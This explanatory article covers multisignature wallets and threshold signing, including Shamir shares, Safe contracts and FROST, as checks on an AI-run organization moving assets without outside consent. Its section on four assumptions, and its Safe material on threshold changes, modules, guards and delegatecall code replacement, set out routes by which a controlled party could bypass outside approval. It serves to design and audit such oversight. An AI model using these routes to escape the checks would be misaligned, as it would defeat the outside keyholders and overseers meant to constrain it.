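# Multi-party key control and threshold signatures as a check on who can move an organization's assets

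## What does it mean to divide control over an asset?

Multi-party key control prevents any single person, firm or machine from moving an asset alone. Several parties each hold a cryptographic key, or part of one, and a transfer goes through only if enough of them approve. Companies use it mostly for crypto assets such as bitcoin, where whoever can produce the right signature can move the money. It might also restrain an organization whose everyday decisions come from AI systems, since software without enough keys cannot make payments, however much of the business it runs.

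### Keys, signatures and ledgers

A private key is a secret number, so large that nobody can find it by guessing. A computer can easily derive a second number from it, the public key, which the owner can show to anyone. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is a third number, which a computer calculates from the private key and one message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key, without learning anything about the private key. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails, so a signature on a payment of 100 coins to one supplier can't be used to authorize a payment of 900 coins to somebody else.

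A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many separate computers keep in identical copies. New transactions go in as batches called blocks, and each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the block before it. If someone altered an old entry, the fingerprints in later blocks would no longer match, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Before accepting a transfer, these computers check that the payer's account has the coins and that the signature matches the key that controls them.

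A blockchain network checks little more than whether a transaction has a valid signature. It does not check who signed, whether the board approved the transfer, or whether the recipient is a thief, so a signature from an AI system counts as much as one from a finance director. Someone who copies a private key can spend just as the owner can, and the owner usually cannot reverse the transfer, though the issuers of some tokens can freeze them. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChainIT Transaction Truth* that control of a key does not establish identity, and that identity does not establish authority to act for an organization. They work for a company that sells controls to fill this gap, so they have a reason to stress it, but the point follows from how signature checking works.

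A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and a payment changes who owes what to whom. According to the official comment on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law for funds transfers in the United States, no money or property passes from payer to payee; the payer causes the payee's bank to owe the payee the amount (South Carolina Senate, *Journal of the Senate*, 1995). Each bank along the way has to act for that to happen. Under New York's version of the law, a bank other than the payee's accepts a payment order by executing it, so until then the customer has only made a request (New York State Senate, *Acceptance of Payment Order*). Banks execute most requests automatically, so careful review isn't guaranteed, but a bank can still hold a payment and question it. A transfer of a crypto asset under a single key involves no such institution, so anyone who wants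 this check has to build it in.

### The power to move and the power to block

The usual way to build it in is a threshold. Under a t-of-n rule there are n key holders, and any t of them are enough to authorize a transfer, while fewer than t are not. A quorum is a particular set of holders large enough to meet the threshold. (The threshold can sit in the rules of the account itself, or in the mathematics of a single key that several parties hold in shares.)

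Suppose a company keeps its reserves in a vault with a 3-of-5 rule. The company holds two keys, and an outside custody firm, a law firm and a representative of the company's owners hold one each. Any three of the five keys can move the reserves, so there are ten combinations that work.

Under the rule, a group of holders can also block every transfer if too few holders remain outside the group to make a quorum. A group of b members leaves n − b others, who fall short of a quorum when n − b is less than t. The smallest blocking group therefore has n − t + 1 members, which in the company vault is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

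| Rule | Holders who can move the asset | Holders who can block it | Keys that can go missing before the asset is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes theft harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. The last column follows from the blocking number, because a lost key has the same effect as a holder who refuses forever. Blocking is a limited power. A blocking group can stop a transfer only before it reaches the ledger, and it cannot choose where the money goes.

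The strength of the check on a company depends on how many keys the company itself controls. If a transfer needs t signatures and the company controls k keys, it needs t − k signatures from outsiders. In the vault, which has a 3-of-5 rule, the company controls two keys, so it needs only one more signature, which any of the three outsiders can provide. Outsiders can block the company's transfer only if all three refuse, since the company is unlikely to help block it.

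A hypothetical example shows how much the number of keys the company holds matters. Suppose a transfer needs three of five keys, and each outside keyholder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular bad transfer, independently of the others. If the company holds two keys, the transfer needs only one of the three outsiders to make that mistake, and the chance that at least one does is about 14%. If the company holds one key, at least two of the four outsiders must make the mistake, and the chance falls to about 1.4%. If it holds none, at least three of the five must, and the chance is about 0.12%.

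If five keys are divided between a company and outsiders, one camp gets at least three, so under a 3-of-5 rule one of them can always act without the other. In the vault, the outsiders hold three keys and could move the reserves against the company's wishes. For each camp to need the other, both must hold fewer than t keys, which is possible only if n is no more than 2t − 2. A 4-of-5 rule meets this condition, but as the table shows, the money becomes inaccessible when two keys are missing instead of three.

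### Two keys before computers

The two-key rule is older than the Cold War missile crews to which popular accounts often trace it. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a commercial use in 1855, when a British railway company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. The company kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open the safes on the way. A career criminal named Edward Ager stole the gold anyway. A contact inside the railway supplied a wax impression of one key, and Ager made an impression of the other key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

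Safe-deposit companies adopted a similar division, with one key for the customer and another for the company. Pedersen recounts that by 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was complaining that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight. The committee worried less about theft than about liability, since a company whose staff had handled both keys would struggle to show that it had not been careless. In 1983, at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider identified them to a gang of robbers, who threatened both and left with three tons of gold. The locks worked in each of these cases, but one party got hold of both halves, by copying, by convenience or by force.

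Bankers distinguish dual control from segregation of duties. Dual control, as the trade site BankersOnline explains it, means that two people are needed to open one item, such as a cash vault with a key and a combination. Segregation of duties means that different people carry out different parts of a transaction, so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one clerk may enter debits to an account while another reconciles it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* treats segregation as a basic defence against fraud, along with rotating staff between duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) says in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) that managers at federal agencies should consider separating the authority to approve an operation from custody of the assets and from the accounting. GAO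 adds that segregation reduces the risk that managers override the controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees may act together.

The company vault is a case of dual control. Its five keyholders all have the same role, which is to approve. Segregation of duties has to be added separately, so a company could easily have dual control without it.

Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is separation of privilege, which holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credit it to an observation Roger Needham made in 1973, and their examples are the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. Once the lock is shut,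 the two keys can be kept in different places and assigned to different programs, organizations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects.

A second key makes it possible to separate responsibility, but it adds security only if responsibility is actually separated. Two keys in one cupboard give roughly the protection of one. Separation also does not guarantee protection against two breaches of trust, or against one deception that reaches both holders. Going from two keys to t-of-n raises the number of failures an attacker needs, but the same reasoning applies.

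### Proposing, approving and changing the rules

Dividing control over an asset involves three jobs, which are often confused. Someone proposes a transfer by specifying the amount, recipient and time. Others approve it with their keys. Someone can also change the rules, for example by replacing a key holder or lowering the approval threshold from three keys to two.

Whoever proposes a transaction has some influence over its approval, even though the proposal itself moves nothing. The proposer decides what the key holders are asked to review and how often, and usually writes the accompanying explanation. Organizations with ordinary finance departments already separate proposing from approving. At the University of Missouri System, for instance, no individual should be in a position to initiate, approve and review the same action.

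The power to change a vault's rules gets less attention, but it can undo the division of control. Suppose a vault requires signatures from three of five key holders, but a company administrator can replace key holders without anyone's approval. The administrator can appoint three friendly holders, who then sign a payment. The vault is still nominally 3-of-5, but its real threshold was always one. More generally, the real threshold is the smallest number of parties who can reach the assets through any sequence of permitted steps, including changes to the vault's rules.

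Saltzer and Schroeder describe this problem for computer files. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make such changes, and so on, until one reaches a rule that O'Hara cannot change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates part of this power in its catalogue of security controls. Under NIST's *Separation of Duties*, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audits, so that somebody else has a chance to notice a change. Noticing a change helps a good deal when a bank can still stop the payment, but less when the transfer is final within minutes.

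### The AI-run organization and four assumptions

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make and carry out most decisions, including preparing payments. It may still have human directors and staff. It differs from other organizations here because AI systems make the proposals, supply most of the information about them, and may also operate whichever keys the organization holds. In the company vault, AI systems would then make every proposal and control two of the five keys.

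The question is then: under which assumptions can an AI-run organization not move assets unless parties it does not control agree?

One can find them by supposing the opposite. Say the reserves have left the vault and no outsider agreed to it. Perhaps the money went by a path that needed no quorum. If there was a quorum, perhaps it met a threshold or a list of holders that the organization had rewritten. If the rule was the original one, then at least one outside key signed, since the organization has only two. Either that key was outside in name only, or its holder signed without understanding what the transfer would do. Those are all the possibilities, and each corresponds to an assumption that has to fail:

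1. The outside holders are independent. Each decides for itself how to use its key, and the organization can neither operate that key nor direct, pay or pressure its holder into signing. Bribery and the slower loss of independence that comes with a comfortable client both fall under this heading. So does anything the holders have in common that could compromise several at once; Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism", which tells designers to minimize the machinery all users depend on, addresses a related danger.

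2. The holders are informed. They can see what a transfer will really do before they approve it. NIST makes this a part of its definition of two-person rules: under NIST's *dual authorization*, at least two authorized persons must be present and act, and each must be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. A holder who cannot detect one adds a signature to the count and little else.

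3. There is no other route to the assets. No spare copy of the keys, recovery procedure or earlier permission lets anyone take the money without a quorum. This is complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, where the system checks every access for authority, and they extend it explicitly to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

4. The organization cannot change the rules. It has no power, alone or through people it appoints, to replace holders, lower the threshold or swap the software that enforces either.

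If all four conditions hold, an outsider who signs has agreed in the ordinary sense of the word. The arrangement doesn't prevent bad agreements, since even an independent and well-informed law firm can approve a foolish investment.

Some of these assumptions are also easier to verify than others. An auditor can often read the threshold and the list of keys directly, and can test whether a holder understands a sample transfer. It is harder to verify that there is no other way to move the asset. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of condition a negative requirement, because showing that no unauthorized use is possible requires anticipating every way of attempting it. Independence is even harder to check from outside, because a ledger doesn't show whether two keys belong to separate firms or sit on the same server.

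## How does a multisignature wallet require several approvals?

A multisignature wallet is an account that requires separate signatures from several keys. Each key holder has a complete private key, and the computers that run the blockchain count the signatures before accepting a transfer. The company doesn't count them, so control of its own servers doesn't help it fake an approval. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest blockchains, handle this differently, and the difference is clearest when somebody wants to change the rule.

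### Bitcoin: a rule attached to the coins

Bitcoin's ledger doesn't keep account balances as such. It lists amounts of bitcoin that nobody has spent yet, and each amount carries a short program, called a script, which sets out what a spender must provide. For the company vault, the script would contain the number 3, the five public keys, the number 5, and an instruction to check signatures against the keys. (Bitcoin programmers usually call the threshold m rather than t.)

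To pay a supplier, the company drafts a transaction that identifies the coins to spend and the supplier's address. Three holders sign it, and someone sends the transaction and the signatures to the network. Every computer that checks the transaction runs the script, which matches each signature to a different key on the list, so one holder can't supply all three. The network rejects the payment unless three signatures match.

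Since 2012, most multisignature wallets have put only a hash of the script on the ledger when they receive money. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that reveals nothing useful about the data itself. The holders reveal the full script when they first spend, and the network checks that it matches the hash. Until then, an outsider can't tell a 3-of-5 address from a 1-of-5 address unless the company shares the script, which anyone can then hash and compare. After the first spend, anyone can see the approval rule and which three keys were used to sign.

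Taproot, a newer type of Bitcoin address introduced in 2021, makes it harder to tell how many approvals a wallet requires. The same coins can have several alternative spending rules, and the spender reveals only the one used. Someone who sees three of five keys sign a payment can't conclude that three were necessary, because another rule that has never been used may require only one.

Nobody can edit the script on existing coins. To replace the law firm, three holders have to send the reserves to a new script that lists another firm's key. The law firm's key still counts toward the three signatures for any coins at the old address, including later payments from customers who don't know about the new one. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the rules simple because a change of key holders is an ordinary payment that needs the same three signatures.

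### Safe: a rule stored in a program

On Ethereum an account can be a smart contract, which is a program that lives on the blockchain and can hold assets. Safe is the best-known multisignature wallet of this kind. As the Safe Foundation, which publishes its documentation, explains, a Safe has no private key at all. It stores a list of owners and a threshold, and its own code decides whether a transaction may go ahead. ("Owner" is Safe's word for a key holder and has nothing to do with who owns the company.)

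Suppose an AI system at the company proposes to pay a supplier 200 coins from the vault. *Safe*, the contract's source code by George and Meissner, defines a transaction by ten values, including the recipient, the amount, any instructions for another contract, the terms for refunding network fees, and a serial number called the nonce. The wallet software hashes these values together with the vault's address and the number that identifies the blockchain. The resulting hash identifies this payment from this vault on this blockchain.

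The key holders sign the hash, normally outside the blockchain, which costs nothing and leaves no public trace until the transaction is submitted. For example, the company might sign with its two keys and the custody firm with one. Anyone can then submit the transaction, even without a key, because the contract checks only the signatures. If a key holder submits it, the submission can count as that holder's approval.

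The contract recomputes the hash from the submitted values and the nonce it has in storage. If someone changed the amount after the signing, the hash will be different and the signatures will no longer match it. The contract then reads the threshold and checks three signatures. For each one, it recovers the signer's address and checks that it is on the list of owners. The addresses must arrive in ascending order, which stops one key from counting twice and takes little computation to check. If any check fails, the transaction fails and the coins stay where they are. If all of them pass, the contract makes the payment and, in the same transaction, raises the nonce by one so that nobody can use the three signatures again.

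The owners can add a guard, a separate contract that runs before and after each of these transactions and can block it. A guard might reject payments above a set amount even when all five holders have signed. Safe Foundation's *Overview* warns that a faulty or malicious guard can block transactions or lock funds, so a badly written guard can block the vault as completely as three holders who refuse to sign.

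The contract checks that three listed keys signed a particular hash, but none of these steps tests whether the key holders understood what they signed. The hash is a string of digits that no person can read as a payment.

### Removing a key holder

A Safe checks signatures against its list of owners at the time the transaction executes. If the law firm signs a payment on Monday and the other holders remove it as an owner on Tuesday, its signature no longer counts on Wednesday, and the payment needs another holder's signature. If a thief steals a key, the remaining holders can therefore remove it with one transaction, whereas in Bitcoin they would have to move the coins to a new address.

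Safe's *removeOwner* reference page specifies that an owner can be removed only through a Safe transaction, so removal needs a quorum. The same call sets the new threshold.

That is a problem for the vault, because by default a Safe uses one threshold for everything. The company holds two keys, so it needs only one outsider's signature to make a payment or to lower the threshold to two, after which it needs no outsiders at all. If an outsider wrongly approves a payment, the vault loses that amount, but wrongly approving a rule change can remove the check on everything left in the vault. The other two outsiders can see the change on the ledger, but only after it takes effect, unless the vault has a time lock that delays such changes.

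The fourth assumption from the previous section, that the organization cannot change the rules, therefore isn't a separate safeguard in a plain Safe. Changing the rules requires the same outside signature as an ordinary payment. If the company held no keys, or if the threshold were four, one mistaken outsider would not be enough for either.

### What the public record shows

Anyone can look up a Safe's owners and threshold for free. Each transaction includes the signatures, so an outsider can usually work out which three of the five keys approved a payment. The contract also publishes a notice, called an event, whenever someone adds or removes an owner or changes the threshold. Bank customers rarely get this much information. To learn who approved a wire transfer, an outsider has to ask the bank or the company and trust the answer.

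The public record has gaps, though. The standard version of the contract on Ethereum's main network publishes less detail about each transaction to save on fees. George and Meissner note that indexing its activity therefore requires a computer that can trace transactions step by step. Proposals that failed to win enough signatures usually leave no record. An outsider can see that the law firm's key didn't sign, but not whether the firm refused, was on holiday or never received the request.

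An owner of a Safe can also be another smart contract instead of one person's key. When such an owner approves a payment, the Safe calls that contract to check whether the approval is valid. The law firm's "key" might be a second multisignature wallet with a 1-of-4 rule, so that any one of four employees can give the firm's approval. If the company can change that second wallet, it controls the law firm's approval.

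Other wallets give signers different weights and require the combined weight of those who approve to reach a threshold. OpenZeppelin, a firm that writes and audits smart-contract code, offers one such wallet. The example in its *Multisig Account* gives Alice a weight of 1, Bob 2 and Charlie 3, and sets the threshold at 4. A comment in the example code lists Bob and Charlie, or all three signers, as the combinations that work, but it omits Alice and Charlie, whose weights also add up to 4. Every valid combination includes Charlie, who can therefore block any payment alone, while Alice and Bob can't approve one without Charlie. Since the comment misses a combination even with only three signers, an outsider reviewing a weighted wallet should work through all of them.

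### Modules and roles that need no quorum

A quorum of owners can enable a module, which is another contract with permission to make transactions from the Safe under its own rules. The Safe Foundation lists daily spending allowances, recurring payments and recovery from lost keys as common uses. When a module initiates a payment, the Safe checks that the module is on its list of enabled modules but does not require any signatures.

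George and Meissner's *Module Manager*, the part of the code that handles modules, describes them as extensions with "unlimited access to a Safe" and warns that a malicious one can take over the Safe completely. Safe's help page *What is a module?* gives an example that could apply to the company vault, in which three of five owners control the Safe but a module also lets one administrator key control it. The owner list and threshold would still look sound, even though the real threshold would be one.

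An ordinary guard checks only the transactions that owners sign, so module transactions need a separate guard. If a company caps large payments with only an ordinary guard, its modules can still make payments above the cap.

Modules can have narrower powers than the administrator key. With a delegated role, the owners let a particular address take certain kinds of action, and a module checks each request against a list of permissions. This would suit an AI-run organization, since its systems could pay routine bills without involving a lawyer. But a payment that fits the permissions needs no quorum, so the protection depends on how well the permissions are chosen.

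Even sensible permissions can fail if the module's code is flawed. Gnosis Pay, a payment-card service that gives each customer a Safe, used two modules from a collection called Zodiac, one to delay withdrawals and one to manage roles. The company's *Post-Mortem* (Youngman, 2026) traces a theft on 1 June 2026 to a flaw in how these modules checked signatures. They called another contract to validate each signature and read the result without checking that the call had succeeded. This let attackers pass off forged approvals as real ones and queue withdrawals from accounts that weren't theirs. They took about $1.5 million, and roughly $300,000 more became inaccessible. Gnosis covered the losses.

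The flaw had been in the code since October 2023 and, as far as the company reports, went unexploited for about two and a half years. The modules were partly a safety measure. *Safe nuevamente bajo ataque pierde 305.000 dólares en criptoactivos* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that two other Safes lost 114.09 ether, worth about $305,000, in October 2026 because an external module accepted instructions from any caller.

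Both thefts went through added modules, so they are weak evidence of a flaw in Safe's own signature checks. Those checks have been closely scrutinized. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) reports on an audit and mathematical verification of more than 40 contracts. But an audit of the core contracts can't cover a module that someone writes and installs later.

### Replacing the code

A small contract called a proxy holds a Safe's assets. It stores the owners and the threshold, but nearly all its logic is in a larger contract that many Safes share. This saves fees because new wallets don't need their own copies of the code.

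The proxy borrows code through an operation called delegatecall, in which one contract runs another's code as though it were its own. The borrowed code can change anything in the proxy's storage, including the address of the shared contract. A quorum can also approve a transaction that uses delegatecall directly. This is useful for bundling several payments into one, but it also allows a single approved transaction to replace the wallet's logic. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the key holders unknowingly approved such a replacement.

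After a wallet's code is replaced, the new code determines what owners and threshold the wallet reports. The wallet could show five owners and a threshold of three while letting one key take everything. An outsider therefore has to check which code the wallet runs before relying on this information, and has to read that code's address from the blockchain's raw storage rather than get it from the wallet.

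### Administrator rights over the asset

StablR, a European issuer of tokens meant to hold the value of one euro or one dollar, used a multisignature wallet to control the creation of new tokens. The Block reported in *StablR's EURR and USDR depeg after attacker mints $13.5 million* (2026) that the wallet had a 1-of-3 rule, meaning that any one of its three keys could approve an action. Blockaid, a security firm, attributed the attack to the theft of one private key. The attacker became an administrator, replaced the owners, and created 8.35 million of the dollar tokens and 4.5 million of the euro tokens.

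A 1-of-3 wallet protects against losing keys but makes theft easier, because a thief can target the worst guarded of the three keys. In this case, the thief benefited from the instant replacement of owners, a feature that is otherwise useful for stopping theft.

The attacker sold tokens with a face value of about $10.4 million into a thin market and, on Blockaid's early estimate, got about $2.8 million for them. The harm to everyone else was larger, with the dollar token falling as low as $0.40. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that StablR suspended token creation and redemption and acknowledged that the tokens in circulation were no longer fully backed.

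The attacker also used the administrator's powers to destroy tokens in other people's wallets. One wallet, which had routinely redeemed tokens with StablR for months, lost about 2.7 million euro tokens without its own keys being used. If the company vault held tokens like these, whoever controlled the issuer's wallet could destroy them all without approval from any of the vault's five key holders, because the 3-of-5 rule does not bind the issuer.

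Public records help only if someone with the power to act reads them in time. Anyone could have looked up StablR's threshold before the attack, and an independent investigator posted about the theft on Saturday evening, while it was still going on. StablR's first public statement came the next morning, about eight hours after the activity had stopped.

Token permissions create a similar exposure on a smaller scale. A wallet can authorize another address to withdraw a token up to some limit, and many applications ask for an unlimited amount. The permission lasts until the wallet cancels it, so the address can withdraw tokens a year after the quorum approved the permission, without asking the signers again.

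### Who chooses the rule?

Some wallets have several rules for approving transactions. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #9* gives the example of an account on the Stellar blockchain with a strict rule, which requires three of five signers and caps daily spending, and a loose rule, which requires one signer and has no cap. Whoever submits a transaction specifies which rule applies.

In a pre-release version of OpenZeppelin's code, the signers' signatures covered the transaction but not the choice of rule. Three people could sign believing the strict rule applied, and the submitter could then switch to the loose one. The signatures would still be valid, and the spending cap would not apply. OpenZeppelin found the bug in an audit and fixed it by requiring signers to sign the choice of rule along with the transaction. It doesn't report any theft.

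This bug matters for an AI-run organization because its systems would probably collect the signatures and submit the transactions. Three honest, attentive outsiders could have approved exactly the payment they saw and still lost the protection they relied on.

The example account is still unsafe after the fix. Its loose rule covers the same tokens as the strict one and has no limit, so the person who holds the loose rule's key can spend them all without tricking anybody. An account with several rules protects an asset only as well as the weakest rule that covers it. A Safe has one threshold for transactions that owners sign, so the submitter can't choose between rules, but each module it enables works like an extra rule.

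### Checking a claim of "3-of-5"

An outsider who wants to confirm that a Safe really needs three of five approvals has to read at least the following on the blockchain:

1. The code. Get the address of the shared contract from raw storage and confirm that it is a published, audited version.
2. The owners and the threshold. If an owner is itself a contract, read that contract's rules and find out who can change them.
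3. The modules. Safe provides a function that lists them. For each one, find out who can use it, what it can spend, who can alter its settings, and whether a module guard restricts it.
4. The guards, and who controls them.
5. The history, starting with the transaction that created the wallet, since a Safe can acquire modules during its initial setup.
6. The assets. Look for token permissions that are still in force, and for issuers or administrators who can freeze, destroy or create the tokens.

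An outsider has less to check for a Bitcoin wallet. They need the full script and must check that its hash matches the address. For a Taproot address, they need every alternative rule and evidence that no single key can bypass them all.

Each of these readings describes the wallet at one moment. A quorum can change a Safe's settings in the next block, about twelve seconds later on Ethereum, so an outsider who relies on the 3-of-5 rule has to keep checking it.

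## How can several parties sign with a key that none of them holds?

In threshold signing, a group has one private key, and each holder has only a share of it. Any t holders can produce a signature together, and nobody ever has the whole key. In a multisignature wallet, by contrast, each holder has a whole private key, and the blockchain counts the signatures. With threshold signing, the blockchain receives one ordinary signature and checks it against one ordinary public key, so the method also works on blockchains without multisignature accounts. Custody firms usually sell threshold signing as "MPC", short for multi-party computation, a broader family of protocols in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs.

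The company vault could work this way, with the company holding shares 1 and 2, the custody firm share 3, the law firm share 4 and the owners' representative share 5, and any three shares being enough to sign.

### Splitting a secret number

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number into shares. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, a curve of the form a + bx + cx², while many parabolas can pass through the same two points.

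For a 3-of-5 rule, someone sets a equal to the secret, picks b and c at random, and gives each holder one point on the curve. Real keys have up to 78 digits. The example here uses only the numbers 0 to 16 and keeps the remainder after division by 17, so 21 becomes 4 and 34 becomes 0. (Division works too. Half of 1 is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 1.)

Suppose the secret is 7 and the random numbers are 3 and 2. The curve is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x², and the shares are:

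- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 21 = 4
- f(3) = 34 = 0
- f(4) = 51 = 0
- f(5) = 72 = 4

Any three holders can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by certain numbers and adding the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

3·12 − 3·4 + 1·0 = 24 = 7

The multipliers, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders take part. When holders 1, 2 and 3 take part, holder 1's coefficient is the product of the other holders' numbers divided by the product of their differences from 1, or (2·3)/((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3. Holders 1, 2 and 5 would use 11, 4 and 3 instead, giving 11·12 + 4·4 + 3·4 = 160, which is also 7 modulo 17.

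Suppose the company tries to find the secret from its own two shares, 12 and 4. By the same formula, the secret is 24 + f(3), or 7 + f(3) after subtracting 17. But f(3) could be any of the 17 numbers, and each gives a different secret. If f(3) were 1, for example, the secret would be 8, and the curve 8 + 10x + 11x² passes through both of the company's points. Since b and c were random, all 17 secrets are still equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because two shares contain no information about the secret.

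Shamir's scheme doesn't by itself give the holders a safe way to sign. If three of them send their shares to one computer, which rebuilds the key and signs a payment, whoever controls that computer can keep a copy of the key and make later payments alone. A 3-of-5 vault would then effectively need only one party's approval after its first payment. In an AI-run organization, the computer that assembles payments would probably be the organization's own.

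### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The same problem arises when the key is created. The simplest method uses a dealer, who picks a key, splits it and sends out the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how to do this and states that the holders have to trust the dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them afterwards. No holder can check that the dealer deleted anything. If the company was the dealer, the outsiders can't rule out a spare copy of the key, so they have only the company's word for the third assumption, that there is no other route to the assets. The same is true if the company splits an existing key into shares.

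Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, describes the basic steps for a closely related purpose:

1. Each holder picks a secret random number and hides it in a random curve, as a dealer would.
2. Each holder sends every other holder one point on that curve.
3. Each holder adds up the points it has received, plus its own. The total is its key share.

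The sum of five parabolas is another parabola, and its secret is the sum of the five original secrets. If the holders picked 2, 9, 4, 15 and 11, the private key is 41, which again reduces to 7. Nobody has to add the secrets. To compute the public key, each holder publishes the public counterpart of their secret number, and the holders add those counterparts.

A dishonest holder could send points that don't lie on one curve, so each holder publishes commitments to its curve. The others use these to check the points they received without learning the secret. A dishonest holder could also choose its own number after seeing the others' public values, to influence the result, so everyone has to commit to a number before anyone reveals anything. With these precautions, one honest contributor is enough to make the key random. The key stays secret only if fewer than three holders pool their shares.

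### Signing with FROST

Schnorr signatures are the easiest kind to produce jointly. They use points on an elliptic curve, which anyone can add or multiply by a number. Let G be a fixed, public point. If the private key is the number x, the public key is the point X = x·G.

To sign a message, a single signer picks a fresh random number k, called a nonce. It is unrelated to a Safe's nonce, which is a serial number. The signer computes R = k·G, then hashes R, the public key X and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and the response z = k + c·x, where x is the private key. Anyone can check it by testing whether z·G = R + c·X. The nonce hides the private key, because someone who knows z and c but not k can't solve for x.

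Apart from the multiplication by c, which is public, the response is just a sum, so each holder can compute a part of it. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 pick the nonces 5, 9 and 2, and the challenge is 4. Each holder adds its nonce to the challenge times its multiplier times its share:

- Holder 1: 5 + 4·3·12 = 149 = 13
- Holder 2: 9 − 4·3·4 = −39 = 12
- Holder 3: 2 + 4·1·0 = 2

The parts add up to 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Someone with the whole key would have computed 16 + 4·7 = 44, which is also 10 modulo 17. The group has produced the same response without anyone using the key, 7.

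This simple version isn't safe. If the group runs many signing sessions at once, a dishonest holder can choose its nonces after seeing the others' and combine the responses into a signature on a message that nobody approved. FROST, which Connolly and colleagues specify, prevents this by giving each signer two nonces:

1. Each signer i picks two nonces, d and e, and sends their public counterparts D and E to a coordinator.
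2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these commitments.
3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the full list and its own number to get a binding factor ρ. It adds up D + ρ·E over all the signers to get R, and computes the challenge c as before.
4. Each signer returns z = d + ρ·e + c·λ·x, where x is now its own key share and λ is its multiplier.
5. The coordinator adds up the responses.

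Changing the message or any commitment changes every binding factor, so a response from one session can't be used in another. Signers must also delete their nonces after one use. If a signer used the same pair of nonces for three different messages, others could work out its key share from the responses.

The coordinator holds no secrets, and FROST stays secure against forgery even if the coordinator is dishonest, so the company's AI systems could do this job. They would decide which holders to ask and what message to send, but they couldn't produce a signature without a third holder. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. The protocol doesn't do this for them. A law firm whose server automatically answers every request is using its key share without judging what it signs.

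One selected signer can stall a session by refusing to respond or by sending a wrong response. The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong response by checking each one against the public counterpart of that signer's key share, and can then start again with three other holders.

### What does the security proof guarantee?

An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 holders can't forge a signature on a message that the honest holders never agreed to sign. This is true even if the attacker has chosen other messages and seen the honest holders sign them.

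For FROST, this guarantee assumes that nobody can work backwards from public keys to private keys, that the hash function behaves like a random one, that the holders generated and distributed their shares securely, and that the software follows the specification. In the vault, the company holds two shares, or t − 1, so the guarantee covers a dishonest company acting alone but not one working with a dishonest outsider. It also doesn't cover an honest outsider who is tricked into approving a bad payment, because the resulting signature isn't mathematically a forgery.

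Threshold protocols differ in how many corrupt parties they tolerate. Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, in *threshold ecdsa learnings*, distinguish protocols that need an honest majority from those with "n − 1 security", which need only one honest party. The second kind gives security "with abort", meaning that corrupt parties can stop a signature but can't forge one. A company that buys threshold signing should ask its vendor which kind it is getting.

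Some firms propose threshold signing for AI agents. Reis and Santos (2025), in *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents*, describe a design in which separate computers hold the key shares and the agent holds only a login key for requesting signatures. The computers reject requests that break limits the user has set, for example on amounts or recipients. Their company, Nillion, has built a demonstration of an agent that trades this way. This is safer than giving the agent the signing key, because the agent can't leak a key it never had. As with a Safe's delegated roles, though, the protection depends on how well the limits are chosen.

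### Why is ECDSA harder?

Ordinary Ethereum accounts and older Bitcoin addresses use a different signature scheme, ECDSA. Reis and Santos put its use at 74 of the 100 largest cryptocurrencies. The signer picks a nonce k and computes R = k·G as before, takes R's horizontal coordinate as a number r, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(m + r·x)

where m is the hash of the message and k⁻¹ is 1 divided by k.

The division is difficult because the holders can't invert their parts of the nonce separately and add the results. If two holders' parts are 2 and 3, the separate inverses modulo 17 add up to 1/2 + 1/3 = 9 + 6 = 15, but the inverse of the whole nonce is 1/5 = 7. The formula also multiplies k⁻¹ by x, and both are secret. If each is a sum of the holders' parts, the product contains terms that combine one holder's part of k⁻¹ with another holder's part of x, and neither holder can reveal its part.

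If the holders of a 3-of-5 vault multiplied their Shamir shares directly, every payment would need all five of them, because the product of two parabolas is a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine.

In 2018 Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published a protocol known as GG18 that avoids this. The three signers first turn their Shamir shares into parts that simply add up to the key. In the example these are 3·12 = 2, −3·4 = 5 and 0, which total 7. Then, in a simplified version of the steps that Reis and Santos give:

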